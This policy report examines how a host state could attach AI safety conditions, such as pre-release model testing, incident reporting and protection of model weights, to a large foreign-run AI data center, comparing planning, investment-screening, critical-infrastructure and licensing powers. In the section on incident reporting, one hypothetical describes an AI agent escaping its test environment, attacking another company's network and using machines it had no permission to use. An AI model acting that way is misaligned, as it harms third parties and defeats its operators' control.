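# Attaching AI safety and governance conditions to frontier compute hosted abroad

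## Who is involved when a country hosts frontier AI compute

The most capable general-purpose AI models run on many thousands of specialized chips working together in large data centers. This computing power is called "compute". Most of it is in the United States, but AI developers and cloud companies also build abroad, where they may find electricity, capital, quicker permits or customers they want to be near. The country where such a data center is located is the host state. Building, connecting or running a site of this size requires public decisions (siting approvals, for short), and governments have long used such decisions to set terms on noise, water or traffic. Similarly, a host condition is a duty that the host state attaches to a siting approval, or to a benefit that comes with the site, such as a tax break. The host conditions discussed here concern AI safety.

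Suppose a US-based frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, wants to build a 300-megawatt (MW) data center campus in a mid-sized allied country. The government there welcomes the investment. In return, it wants its AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, to be able to test the developer's models before release. It also wants the developer to report serious incidents and protect its models against theft to an agreed standard. Can the government get these commitments, or would the developer go elsewhere? Which company would have to make them, and what legal power could the government use?

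A 300 MW campus is large but not exceptional. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which by December 2025 ran an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on somewhat more than 200 MW. The paper's financial model values a typical 100 MW data center in the United States at roughly $10 billion over its lifetime. A 300 MW campus would therefore be worth about $30 billion, if value grows in step with power. Bigger sites exist and more are coming. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 60 very large AI data centers in operation or under construction in July 2026.

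### The companies behind one campus

The landowner is often a property company with no interest in AI. The operator runs the data center day to day, handling power, cooling, guards and repairs. The chips, which may belong to the operator or to someone else, are the expensive part. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts computing equipment at about 80 percent of capital spending. A hyperscaler, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, runs cloud data centers on a very large scale and rents out computing. The developer trains the models, and is a tenant if it rents capacity in someone else's data center.

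One company can fill several of these roles. Google trains frontier models, runs a cloud and, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' account, holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. If Google wanted the 300 MW campus, the host state might have only one company to negotiate with, and it would be the right one. But Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share of five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It is therefore more likely that a hyperscaler would build the campus on a local firm's land and fill it with chips, and that a developer would lease some or all of the capacity. A local company can also do the building. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported in late 2024 that the Abu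 Dhabi company G42 was building data centers as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft.

Cloud companies also offer developers' models to their own customers, on their own machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developer may then lack operational control over that compute and be unable to switch it to research. A campus could therefore run a developer's models even if the developer controlled none of its machines.

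### What the chips do there

AI chips do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a model learns from very large amounts of data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call training the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Developers also use inference in their own research, so it is part of developing models as well as deploying them.

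A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The total is the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. For example, if 100,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second (an illustrative figure) for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. "FLOP per second" measures a machine's speed, regardless of how long it runs.

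Whether a campus is used for training or inference matters to the host state because it affects why a developer would build there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) observes that inference benefits from being near users, which shortens delays and lowers the cost of moving data, while training depends far less on location. A developer that wants to serve customers in the region therefore has a reason to be there that a developer looking only for a place to train lacks. The host may not know which use the developer intends, and the use can change after the campus opens.

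### Approvals bind the site, and the models belong to someone else

This division of roles creates the central difficulty, because an approval binds the applicant, or whoever builds or runs the campus, while the safety demands in the example concern the developer's models and conduct. An operator can post guards, control who enters the halls and report a break-in, but it cannot normally let a government test a tenant's unreleased model, and it will not know that the model misbehaved in an experiment on another continent.

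Suppose the developer trains its next model in Texas, decides in California to release it, and then copies it to the campus to serve customers. The host state's institute had asked to test the model before release. But the training and the release decision both took place in the United States, and the hyperscaler that holds the permit had no part in either. It could pass the duty on to the developer through a flow-down clause, a contract term that makes a tenant accept a duty imposed on the operator. The host would then depend on a contract between two foreign companies, one of which is the other's customer. If the developer refuses, the host can perhaps act against the campus, but the model will keep running everywhere else.

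International law can give more than one state a claim to regulate frontier compute hosted abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two principles that matter most. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The host state therefore has a territorial claim over the campus, while the United States has a nationality claim through the hyperscaler and the developer.

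Overlaps of this kind are common. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, representing 48 percent of the investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Operators from the host country accounted for 11 percent of all investment. These figures are rough because they come from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 and use investment as a proxy for computing capacity. The researchers also could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment, and they counted cloud providers as operators, although the two can be different companies at the same site. Whatever the exact share, a legal claim over a data center does not by itself give a country control over it. As the researchers warn,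 control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

### Where the state decides

A project passes through a series of stages, and the host state makes decisions at only some of them. The order varies between countries, and several stages usually overlap.

| Stage | What happens | Does the host state decide something? |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A company buys or leases the site | Yes, if the land is public or a foreign buyer needs consent; otherwise often no |
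| Planning | Authorities examine the building and its effects on the surroundings | Yes |
| Grid connection | The network company finds capacity for 300 MW and gives the project a place in the queue | Directly if the state owns the grid; otherwise through the rules it sets for the network company |
| Investment clearance | The government reviews the foreign investor | Yes, where the country screens foreign investment and the deal falls within the rules |
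| Construction | Contractors put up the halls, cooling and power equipment | Mostly checks on compliance with earlier approvals |
| Chip installation | Servers arrive and technicians connect them | Rarely; the United States may decide, through export licenses |
| Operation | The developer or other tenants train and run models | Only if a law, license or contract gives the state a continuing power |
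| Expansion | The operator adds halls and asks for more electricity | Usually yes, since planning and grid questions return |

The host makes most of its decisions well before any models run on the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the first chips start running about 22 months after project approval in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They count a project as approved once it has its major permits and a confirmed source of power. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year for a 100 MW site. The figures are approximate medians for a major operator, drawn partly from announced schedules. They leave out the early search for land and permits, which can be long. The company Colt, for example, took six years from buying land in Mumbai to begin operating a 100 MW data center.

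For the 300 MW campus, the government would set its condition about two to four years before the developer runs anything there. The models it wants to test would not exist yet, and the tenant may not be known if a hyperscaler builds first and finds customers later. Chips typically arrive at the end of construction, so the largest part of the investment comes after the main approvals. Once models are running on the site, expansion is the only stage that regularly brings the company back to the authorities.

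### Where AI compute stands today

The United States has by far the largest share of the world's AI compute, and its share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from October, gives Epoch AI's latest estimate that the United States accounts for 72 percent of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 and 78 percent of that acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips but about 10 percent of the compute measured by performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. If the percentages are comparable, all other countries together have less than a fifth. Epoch AI worked largely from customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging.

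Electrical capacity gives a similar picture. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the capacity of identified AI-oriented data centers at 13.8 gigawatts in 2024, with 67 percent in the United States. It projects that in 2030 the American share will be 73 percent and the United Kingdom will rank third, with 1.4 gigawatts. A single 300-megawatt campus would be more than a fifth of that British total, so one project can be a large share of a host country's capacity even if it adds very little to the world total.

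Europe has less AI compute than the size of its economy would suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute at less than 5 percent in 2025. In June 2026, they found no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. In such countries, a host condition would mainly apply to sites that companies have not yet built.

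The number of host countries is harder to establish. The commonly cited figure is 32, from a University of Oxford study by Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that figure and the finding that more than 150 countries have practically no AI computing capacity. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study covered the public cloud regions of nine selected providers from the United States, China and Europe, so its count would miss private clusters and government supercomputers. The study is better evidence of who runs the sites. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* gives its totals as 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones.

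A map of data centers does not show who uses them, since customers can reach many of the machines remotely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this caveat about its own data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that a large part of the world's AI compute is not held by the top frontier developers, so a country that hosts many chips may host little frontier work.

### Why a host might want conditions, and why it might not get them

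One reason is that hosting gives a country some control over physical infrastructure. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good point of intervention because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny users access to it, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Transformer reported in 2024 that the country housing compute gains influence over safety rules and over who may use the chips. Richardson and colleagues interpret their figures on foreign operators to mean that countries that host without conditions may have less say than they expected.

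Hosts also carry some of the risk. Brookings notes that Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, and it lists model theft and sabotage among the other dangers of building abroad. Brookings writes from an American perspective and is also concerned about the influence hosts could gain. If developers come to depend on foreign sites, the host states could use that dependence in a dispute, and moving away would be expensive.

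The main reason for doubt is that the company can take its project to another country before it builds. In a World Bank working paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modeled trade in AI compute across 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because chips make up most of the cost and sell at world prices. Modest friction from regulation, finance or lack of trust can therefore cancel a host's advantage from cheap power. But Lokshin did not model safety conditions, and he says stable regulation and enforceable data rules help make a host credible to buyers.

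## Powers to refuse or attach conditions to a data center

A government that wants safety commitments from the 300 MW campus needs a law that lets it refuse the project or limit how the campus runs. Many countries have three such laws: planning law, foreign investment screening and critical infrastructure law. Legislatures wrote all three for other purposes, which restricts the conditions officials can attach. A fourth option, an operating license for large AI data centers, would probably require a new statute.

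### Planning permission

In England, putting up a building or materially changing the use of land requires planning permission. The local council usually decides whether to grant it. A government minister decides some appeals and projects in a separate regime for nationally significant infrastructure. Under section 70 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, a council may attach conditions "as they think fit", but the courts have limited that power.

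In *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980), the House of Lords set three tests for planning conditions. A condition must serve a planning purpose, fairly and reasonably relate to the development, and not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it. National planning policy has a longer, overlapping list, which requires a condition to be necessary, relevant to planning, relevant to the development, enforceable, precise and reasonable in all other respects.

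Suppose the council grants permission on condition that "the tenant must give the state's AI institute access to its models". Better drafting could fix some of the condition's faults. The council could define "access" and "models" to make the condition precise. It could also replace the duty with a ban on using the halls for AI until the tenant has signed an agreement with the institute. English lawyers call this a Grampian condition, and councils use it when the applicant cannot perform the required act itself. The council would then only need to check whether a signed agreement exists.

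However the condition is worded, though, it does not serve a planning purpose. The data halls make the same noise and use the same water whether or not the institute has tested the model. The council could not have refused permission because of how a tenant's model behaves, so it cannot claim that the condition is necessary to make the campus acceptable. Authorities do consider the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant, but an explosion harms the plant's neighbors, whereas a dangerous model can do the same damage from a server in any country.

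In *R (Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019), a company proposing a wind turbine had promised 4 percent of its turnover to a local community fund, and the council made the promise a condition of planning permission. The Supreme Court held the permission unlawful because the payments served no planning purpose and had no real connection with the use of the land. It also declined to update the *Newbury* tests to suit government policy that favored such payments. A ministerial policy calling for model access would probably not make a condition requiring it lawful either.

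A planning agreement would not solve the problem either. Under section 106 of the 1990 Act, a landowner can accept obligations that restrict how the land is used, require particular activities or uses on it, or require payments to the authority. Access to a tenant's model does not fit easily into any of these categories. The council may count the agreement in the project's favor only if it is necessary in planning terms, directly related to the development and proportionate to it. The agreement also would not bind a customer who only buys computing time, because that customer has no interest in the land. The developer could sign a separate contract with the institute, but the council could not treat it as a reason to grant permission.

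Parliament could change this by statute, but current reform in England has a different aim. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) describes five government tests on electricity costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and national security. The security test concerns having enough secure computing capacity in Britain, and none of the five covers access to models. The tests are voluntary, except that "strategic" projects must meet them to qualify for help such as priority for a grid connection. A draft national policy statement, open for consultation until January 8, 2027, would create a presumption of consent for data centers in the national infrastructure regime. If the government adopts it, ministers will find it harder to threaten to refuse the largest projects.

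Planning conditions are strong for matters that do concern land. They bind later owners and occupiers for as long as the development or use they govern continues. A council generally has ten years to act on a breach, and ignoring its enforcement notice is an offense punishable by an unlimited fine.

Local decisions can also stop a project. The Business Times' *Sydney data centre plan scrapped by developer after community backlash* reported that the property company Goodman withdrew plans for a A$1.2 billion data center about 20 meters from the nearest home in a Sydney suburb. Anthropic, a frontier developer, backs the Western Downs Digital Park in Queensland. Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*, reported that the project cleared a federal check on November 25, 2026 but still needed the local council's decision. A council can therefore veto a frontier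 developer's site even when it has almost no power to set terms for the developer's models.

### Foreign investment screening

Investment screening gives the government more freedom. In Australia the Treasurer, a cabinet minister, decides whether to approve proposals, with advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB). The government's *Australia’s Foreign Investment Policy* (2026) states that proposals should proceed unless they are contrary to the national interest or, for some deals, to national security. The governing statute, the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, defines neither term, and the Treasurer judges each case.

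A land purchase can trigger a review. Under the Australian Government's *Guidance Note 4 Commercial Land* (2026), foreign investors generally need approval to acquire vacant commercial land at any price. The threshold for developed commercial land is A$347 million, or A$75 million if the land is sensitive. For investors from certain free trade partners, it is A$1,498 million.

The type of business can also trigger a foreign investment review. The Australian Government's *Guidance Note 8 National Security* (2023) requires approval before a foreign investor starts, or takes a direct interest in, a data center that holds classified information or handles "business critical data" for a government or a critical infrastructure company. A direct interest is generally a 10 percent stake or some influence over management, whatever the price, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Startup Investment*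 (2026). Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to run critical infrastructure, according to Allens' *Expansion in scope of transactions subject to FIRB approval rules* (2021). A campus that only trains a foreign developer's models might hold neither kind of data, and whether it is reviewed would then depend on the land.

A foreign investor may not need new approval to expand a data center. The Australian Government's security guidance gives the example of a foreign-owned gas storage company that doubles its capacity, which needs no new approval because the company is not starting a new business. The same reasoning could apply to a data center operator that adds halls on land it already holds.

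Section 74 of the Act lets the Treasurer attach conditions necessary to protect the national interest. FIRB's *Protecting the National Interest* (2020) lists common ones, including cybersecurity arrangements, limits on who can see data and where it is stored, and reports of data breaches. Conditional approvals usually require an independent audit, unless the risk is low or the conditions concern only tax. McCullough Robertson's *FIRB Reforms Article Series* (2020) describes conditions requiring a data storage facility to hold particular certificates. The United States obtains comparable commitments through mitigation agreements, in which a company accepts security duties to get a deal cleared. Conditions requiring security standards and reports of break-ins therefore have close precedents.

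Model testing is a harder case. The national interest test is undefined, so the Treasurer could argue that an untested frontier model threatens national security. Australian Government policy also requires investments to be consistent with the government's wider objectives, and refers data center investors to published expectations. The expectations create no new legal obligations, as Mondaq's *Data Centre Projects In Australia* points out, but they affect which proposals get priority.

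An investor could argue that screening addresses risks from foreign ownership, while the risk here comes from a model that Australians can use over the internet whoever owns the campus. According to FIRB, a condition must also apply to the person taking the action that needs approval, so a hyperscaler that invests would need a flow-down clause to secure tests of its tenant's model. FIRB's non-binding principles cover whether the investor can carry out a condition and whether officials can monitor it, and the hyperscaler could object on both grounds.

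Conditions are also hard to tighten later. They reflect the risks on the day of the decision, and the Treasurer can normally vary them only if the investor agrees or suffers no disadvantage. The government could not easily replace a testing method from 2026 with a stricter one when the campus opens in 2029. A last-resort power allows new conditions or a forced sale when national security risks emerge, but only in exceptional circumstances. The Treasurer also has ten years to call in investments that fall outside the mandatory rules but raise security concerns.

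An investor approved to start a data center as a national security business generally has 12 months to begin operating, extendable to 24, according to Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia*. Large campuses take longer than that to build, so investors must seek variations or apply again. Investors consider this a burden, but it helps the host by giving the Treasurer another chance to set terms closer to the opening. The government has announced reforms that may lengthen the period.

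Allens' *10 Enforcement* gives the maximum criminal penalty for an individual who breaches a condition as ten years in prison, a fine of 15,000 penalty units, or both. For a company, the maximum is a fine of 150,000 units, which Clayton Utz's *Foreign investment compliance reporting* converted to A$33.3 million. The government raises the value of a unit over time. Civil penalties can reach 2.5 million units, or A$555 million at Clayton Utz's rate, which is a little over 1 percent of the $30 billion campus.

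Approvals often carry conditions, and formal refusals are rare. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) counts 1,362 approvals of commercial proposals in 2024–25, about a third of them with conditions, and no prohibitions. Investors withdrew 131 applications. Dechert says they tend to withdraw rather than wait for a rejection, so approval is harder to get than the absence of prohibitions suggests.

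### When the developer only rents

Australian law treats a lease or license to occupy land as an interest in land if it can last more than five years, including options to renew, according to Allens' *4.1 Australian land and interests in Australian land*. A developer that rents a whole data hall for ten years may therefore need approval. The value thresholds still apply, and a US developer would have the A$1,498 million threshold for free trade partners. A developer that buys computing time on a hyperscaler's machines occupies no land and owns no part of the operator, so the current rules probably don't cover the purchase.

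The government wants its powers to cover some of these arrangements. Mondaq's *How Long Does Australian FIRB Approval Take* reports a plan, announced in May 2026, for stronger powers over investors who gain influence through debt, offtake contracts or other means short of ownership. An offtake contract commits a customer to buy a project's output, much as a developer might reserve most of a campus for years. The plan is not law, and Dechert expects consultation on draft legislation towards the end of 2026 or in 2027.

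A tenant can affect the decision even if it files nothing. A Treasurer who considers a likely tenant risky can delay the operator's approval or require terms in its tenant contracts. Mallesons asks FIRB to brief investors individually about customers, because companies that sell AI computing from rented space may not know their main customers when they invest.

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is wider on this point. It covers British investors as well as foreign ones, and a minister in the Cabinet Office decides cases. Buyers must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company that does specified work in any of 17 sensitive areas. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on notifiable acquisitions* lists AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure among these areas.

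The minister can also call in acquisitions of assets, although acquirers don't have to notify the government of them. Clifford Chance's *Data centres and UK national security briefing* (2021) notes that the Act covers certain interests in assets and intellectual property as well as in companies. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or use it more than before. Land and movable equipment count as assets, so a lease of a data hall or of particular servers seems to qualify. An ordinary cloud subscription less clearly qualifies, because the customer buys a service and gets no right over any particular machine.

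The minister can set terms that are necessary and proportionate to deal with a national security risk. In rare cases, the government may block or unwind the deal, according to techUK's *National Security & Investment Act* (2021). The terms last until the minister changes or revokes them, so they are easier to update than Australian conditions. A company that breaks them faces a fine of up to £10 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years.

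Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons could fall under national security, but tests for unfair treatment of consumers would not. The Act also applies only to acquisitions, so the minister may have nothing to review if a hyperscaler installs a new model on a campus it has owned for years.

### The review of ByteDance's Australian data center

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, wants to build a 100 MW data center in New South Wales or Victoria. BeBeez's *TikTok waiting on permission to build Australian data center* (2025) reported that ByteDance had been considering an Australian site since 2024 and had asked local companies for proposals. ByteDance had no approval by December 1, 2025. In October 2026, a law firm's article on Mondaq still cited the project as one stalled by security scrutiny. It described more than a year of review over foreign ownership, control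 and access to sensitive infrastructure, and reported neither a decision nor a withdrawal.

A review of more than a year is odd because the law sets deadlines. The Treasurer has 30 days to decide, can add up to 90, and can add another 90 by publishing an interim order, for a total of 210 days. If the period runs out without a decision, the proposal counts as approved. The length of the review therefore suggests that ByteDance agreed to extensions, withdrew and filed again, or was still in talks and had not formally applied.

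Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these happened. Treasury argued in a letter that it owes every applicant confidentiality (Right to Know, 2025). In University of Technology Sydney research on Chinese investors, people in the industry called the system "a black box" (UTS, 2026). FIRB declined the researchers' requests for more data.

The case shows that a host can delay a data center for a long time without formally refusing it. It provides little evidence about whether a company would accept safety conditions, because no public account mentions an offer of terms. The reported concerns are also about ownership and access, and a US developer would raise different ones.

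In Finland, a minister's objection to a data center's tenant came after approval and did not stop the project. The defense ministry approved the investment in TikTok's first Finnish data center in 2024. The Standard's *TikTok to build a second billion-euro data centre in Finland* reports that the economy minister later publicly urged the property developer to reconsider its tenant. TikTok kept the site and then announced a second one.

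### Critical infrastructure law

Critical infrastructure law applies while a data center is running, so officials do not have to predict years ahead what its tenants will do. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which the Home Affairs department administers, covers data centers that store or process certain data for governments or critical infrastructure companies. The possible duties, according to Mondaq, include registering the facility, reporting cyber incidents and maintaining a risk management program. They last as long as the facility qualifies and apply regardless of who owns it. A training campus with no government or critical infrastructure customers could fall outside the Act.

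The operator must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact and within 72 hours if it has a lesser relevant impact. Failure to report carries a civil penalty of 50 penalty units, which a court can multiply by five for a company. At the penalty unit value Clayton Utz gives, the multiplied penalty is A$55,500, which would hardly matter to a hyperscaler.

The European Union has heavier penalties. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* explains that data center operators are "essential" entities under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2. They must register with national authorities, manage cyber risks, and give an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours. Senior managers can be personally liable, and member states must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

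These laws define incidents by what happens to a facility's computers, data and services. An operator may well have to report it if someone breaks in and copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the operator has no incident to report if the model gives a user working instructions for a biological weapon, because the servers are running normally and nobody has broken in.

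An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, makes the distinction harder to make. If an agent leaves its test environment and attacks another company's network, that company has suffered a cyber incident. The campus may have suffered one too, if the agent got into machines it had no permission to use. If the agent worked only from its tenant's servers, the operator might notice unusual traffic, but the tenant would know far more about what went wrong.

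A legislature could extend the definition of an incident to cover unsafe conduct by a model, but it would also have to place the reporting duty on the tenant developing the model. Otherwise the duty would fall on the data center operator, which knows less about the model than the developer does. A&O Shearman warn that operators cannot pass their critical infrastructure obligations down to tenants. A contract can divide the tasks between them, but the operator remains answerable to the regulator.

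Security standards fit better, since operators are already responsible for risk management. The *Factsheet for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) from CISC, Australia's critical infrastructure regulator, advises companies that use cloud or shared data centers to consider access controls and foreign ownership. The advice is meant to protect sensitive operational information about critical infrastructure, so a government that wanted model weights protected against foreign intelligence services would have to write that requirement separately.

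### A dedicated operating license

A legislature can regulate the operation of data centers directly by requiring an operating license. The statute would prohibit anyone from running an AI data center above a certain size without a license, name a regulator, and state the purposes for which the regulator may set conditions. If model safety is one of those purposes, the objection that defeats the planning condition would not apply.

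The threshold determines which sites need a license. Electrical capacity is easy to check, but a 100 MW threshold would also include large data centers that do no frontier AI work. Total computing performance is a better guide to what a site can do, though the regulator would need to know which chips the site contains. A threshold based on the FLOP used to train a model targets the most capable models, but if it counted only training done on the site, a campus used only for inference would never reach it.

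The regulator would also need to change conditions as models change. Under Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the regulator can attach safety conditions when it grants a site license or at any later time. A data center license could work the same way, or need renewal every five years. Either would let the host reconsider the terms after models are running. Investors would object because they would have spent most of the money by then, so the statute might limit changes to listed subjects and allow appeals.

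If only the operator held a license, the host would depend on flow-down clauses in the operator's contracts to bind tenants. The legislature could instead require a second license for any tenant that trains or runs frontier models on the site. The testing and reporting duties would then fall directly on the tenant, and the operator could rent only to licensed tenants.

Penalties could include fines, suspension and loss of the license. A power to suspend one tenant's use would be a more credible threat than closing the whole campus, which would also hurt other customers. Losing its machines would put pressure even on a foreign developer that has no local assets and might ignore a fine.

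International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported in October that the Australian government was consulting on mandatory standards that would include frontier model safety. The proposed standards are not yet law.

The table ranks the four powers by legal suitability for each safety demand, with 1 as the best fit. The ranking does not account for how long a new statute would take.

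| Power | Access for model testing | Incident reporting | Security standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating license | 1: can bind the developer directly | 1: can cover model conduct and cyber incidents | 1: can include protection of model weights |
| Investment screening | 2: arguable on national security grounds, but needs a reviewable deal | 3: breach reports have precedents, but only for approved deals | 3: common, though Australian conditions are hard to update |
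| Critical infrastructure law | 3: the operator cannot give access to a tenant's model | 2: continuing duty, limited to incidents affecting the facility | 2: continuing duty, with customer data and services as the main concern |
| Planning permission | 4: no planning purpose | 4: no planning purpose for reports on models | 4: limited to physical features such as fences and layout |

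## Grid priority, tax relief and other rewards for meeting conditions

A government can also keep its ordinary permit rules unchanged and reward projects that accept its terms. The company behind the 300 MW campus could refuse model testing and still build, but it would not get the reward. This approach is easier to defend legally, because no company is entitled to special help. However, it works only if the company wants the reward enough to accept the condition.

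### Why a place in the grid queue is valuable

An early electricity connection is the scarcest thing a government can offer a data center in Great Britain. According to Mondaq's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026), the queue of projects with connection offers grew from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Proposed data centers account for about 73 GW, which exceeds the country's peak demand of about 45 GW. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) notes that the energy regulator, Ofgem, considers many of these roughly 315 schemes speculative. They still hold places in the queue, and Mondaq's *Too Big To Ignore* reports waits of up to 15 years.

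Waiting years for a grid connection destroys much of a project's value. If a company discounts future income by 8 percent a year, a five-year delay removes almost a third of the project's present value, and a 15-year delay removes more than two-thirds. A subsidy would have to make up that loss, and it would not bring the electricity any sooner. Microsoft pulled out of a deal over a planned £2 billion AI data center in Essex, reportedly after the network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

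Priority also costs the government little, since most of the burden falls on other projects, which may wait longer. Competing on the price of electricity would be expensive. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) cites a think tank's finding that powering a data center costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. But a government can't give priority to everyone, because priority is only valuable if most projects don't have it.

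### The Data Centre Covenant

The British government made this kind of offer in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published alongside the Budget on October 28, 2026. The Covenant is a policy, not a law, and only "strategic" projects that want extra help must meet its five tests.

| Test | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Pay the energy costs the site creates and make credible commitments for the grid capacity requested |
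| Local communities | For strategic sites, agree a Local Benefit Plan with investment linked to the size of the development |
| Environment | Design new sites for a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, limit demand on public water and reuse heat where practical |
| Jobs and industry | Create lasting jobs, pay for apprenticeships, favor British suppliers and contribute to British AI hardware |
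| Security | Provide secure computing for critical services, share information with the government and exceed baseline cyber standards |

Power usage effectiveness is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A score of 1.3 means cooling and other overheads add 30 percent.

The security test, headed "Strengthen Britain's security", is the one that might cover AI models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer quote its central aim as secure, resilient "access to compute for critical services and national priorities". According to Legal 500, the test includes secure computing for the National Health Service (NHS) and other public services, information-sharing with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre, and cyber standards above the baseline. ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* also lists plans for foreseeable disruption and participation in government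 exercises on how to prioritize essential services.

These duties concern the data center and the public services that rely on it. They do not include testing a model or reporting its dangerous behavior. The closest duty is information-sharing, which might cover the theft of a model's weights, but it would be a stretch to read it as requiring access to a tenant's unreleased model. The Treasury lists "secure access to AI models locally" among its reasons for wanting more data centers, but there "access" means that people in Britain can use the models, not that officials can examine them.

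The finance minister, John Healey, described the same aim in November. LBC's *Chancellor keen for more UK data centres* quotes him as wanting NHS data used with AI, and AI used for national security, to stay in Britain. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government resisted a "kill switch" amendment to the bill, which would place statutory cyber duties on data centers. The amendment would have let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon.

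### What strategic projects receive

The main reward is faster access to the grid. The government plans to reserve future capacity for strategic projects and give them capacity freed up when other projects leave the queue. It will also look for spare capacity that could be available before 2030. Projects that ministers consider "exceptionally strategic" may get permission to generate power on site until their connection is ready.

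A new Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the Minister for AI with support from Treasury and energy ministers, will coordinate this help. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, only projects with a sponsor will be considered. The sponsor can be a government department, a devolved government or a regional mayor's authority. Officials will then assess each sponsored project against a Strategic Framework Document, which the government has not yet published.

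Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) lists other gaps. The government has not defined "strategic" or "exceptionally strategic". It also has not said when companies must show that they meet the tests, who will judge the evidence, or how anyone will enforce the commitments. It intends to have the selection rules ready for the next round of connection applications, in mid-2027.

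The largest uncertainty concerns companies that already have a connection date. According to Legal 500, the Covenant commits the government to helping transfer pre-2030 connection contracts to strategic projects where necessary. According to a consultation response published the same day, the government is only considering such transfers. Neither document explains whether the current holder must consent or would receive compensation. If the government can force transfers, the offer would start to work like a penalty, because a company that declines the Covenant's terms could lose a connection it already has.

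It is also unclear how much the Covenant will change what companies do. Walter Kulvik, a lawyer quoted by ITPro, said major data center companies already budget for local investment and jobs. If so, the government may be trading grid capacity for commitments it would have received anyway. Model testing would be a clearer gain for the government if developers would not otherwise agree to it.

### How the tests would enter planning decisions

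The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published its *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) on the same day as the Covenant, and the consultation on it is still open. According to the draft, the final version would guide the Planning Inspectorate, which examines applications under the nationally significant infrastructure regime, and the minister who decides them.

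Data centers do not enter this regime automatically, but since January 2026 a company has been able to ask a minister to move its project there instead of applying to the local council, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres And The NSIP Regime*. The government now proposes a 100 MW threshold for national significance, which the 300 MW campus would exceed. A House of Commons committee is examining the draft policy statement. UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026) includes questions about the threshold and whether the draft deals properly with security risks.

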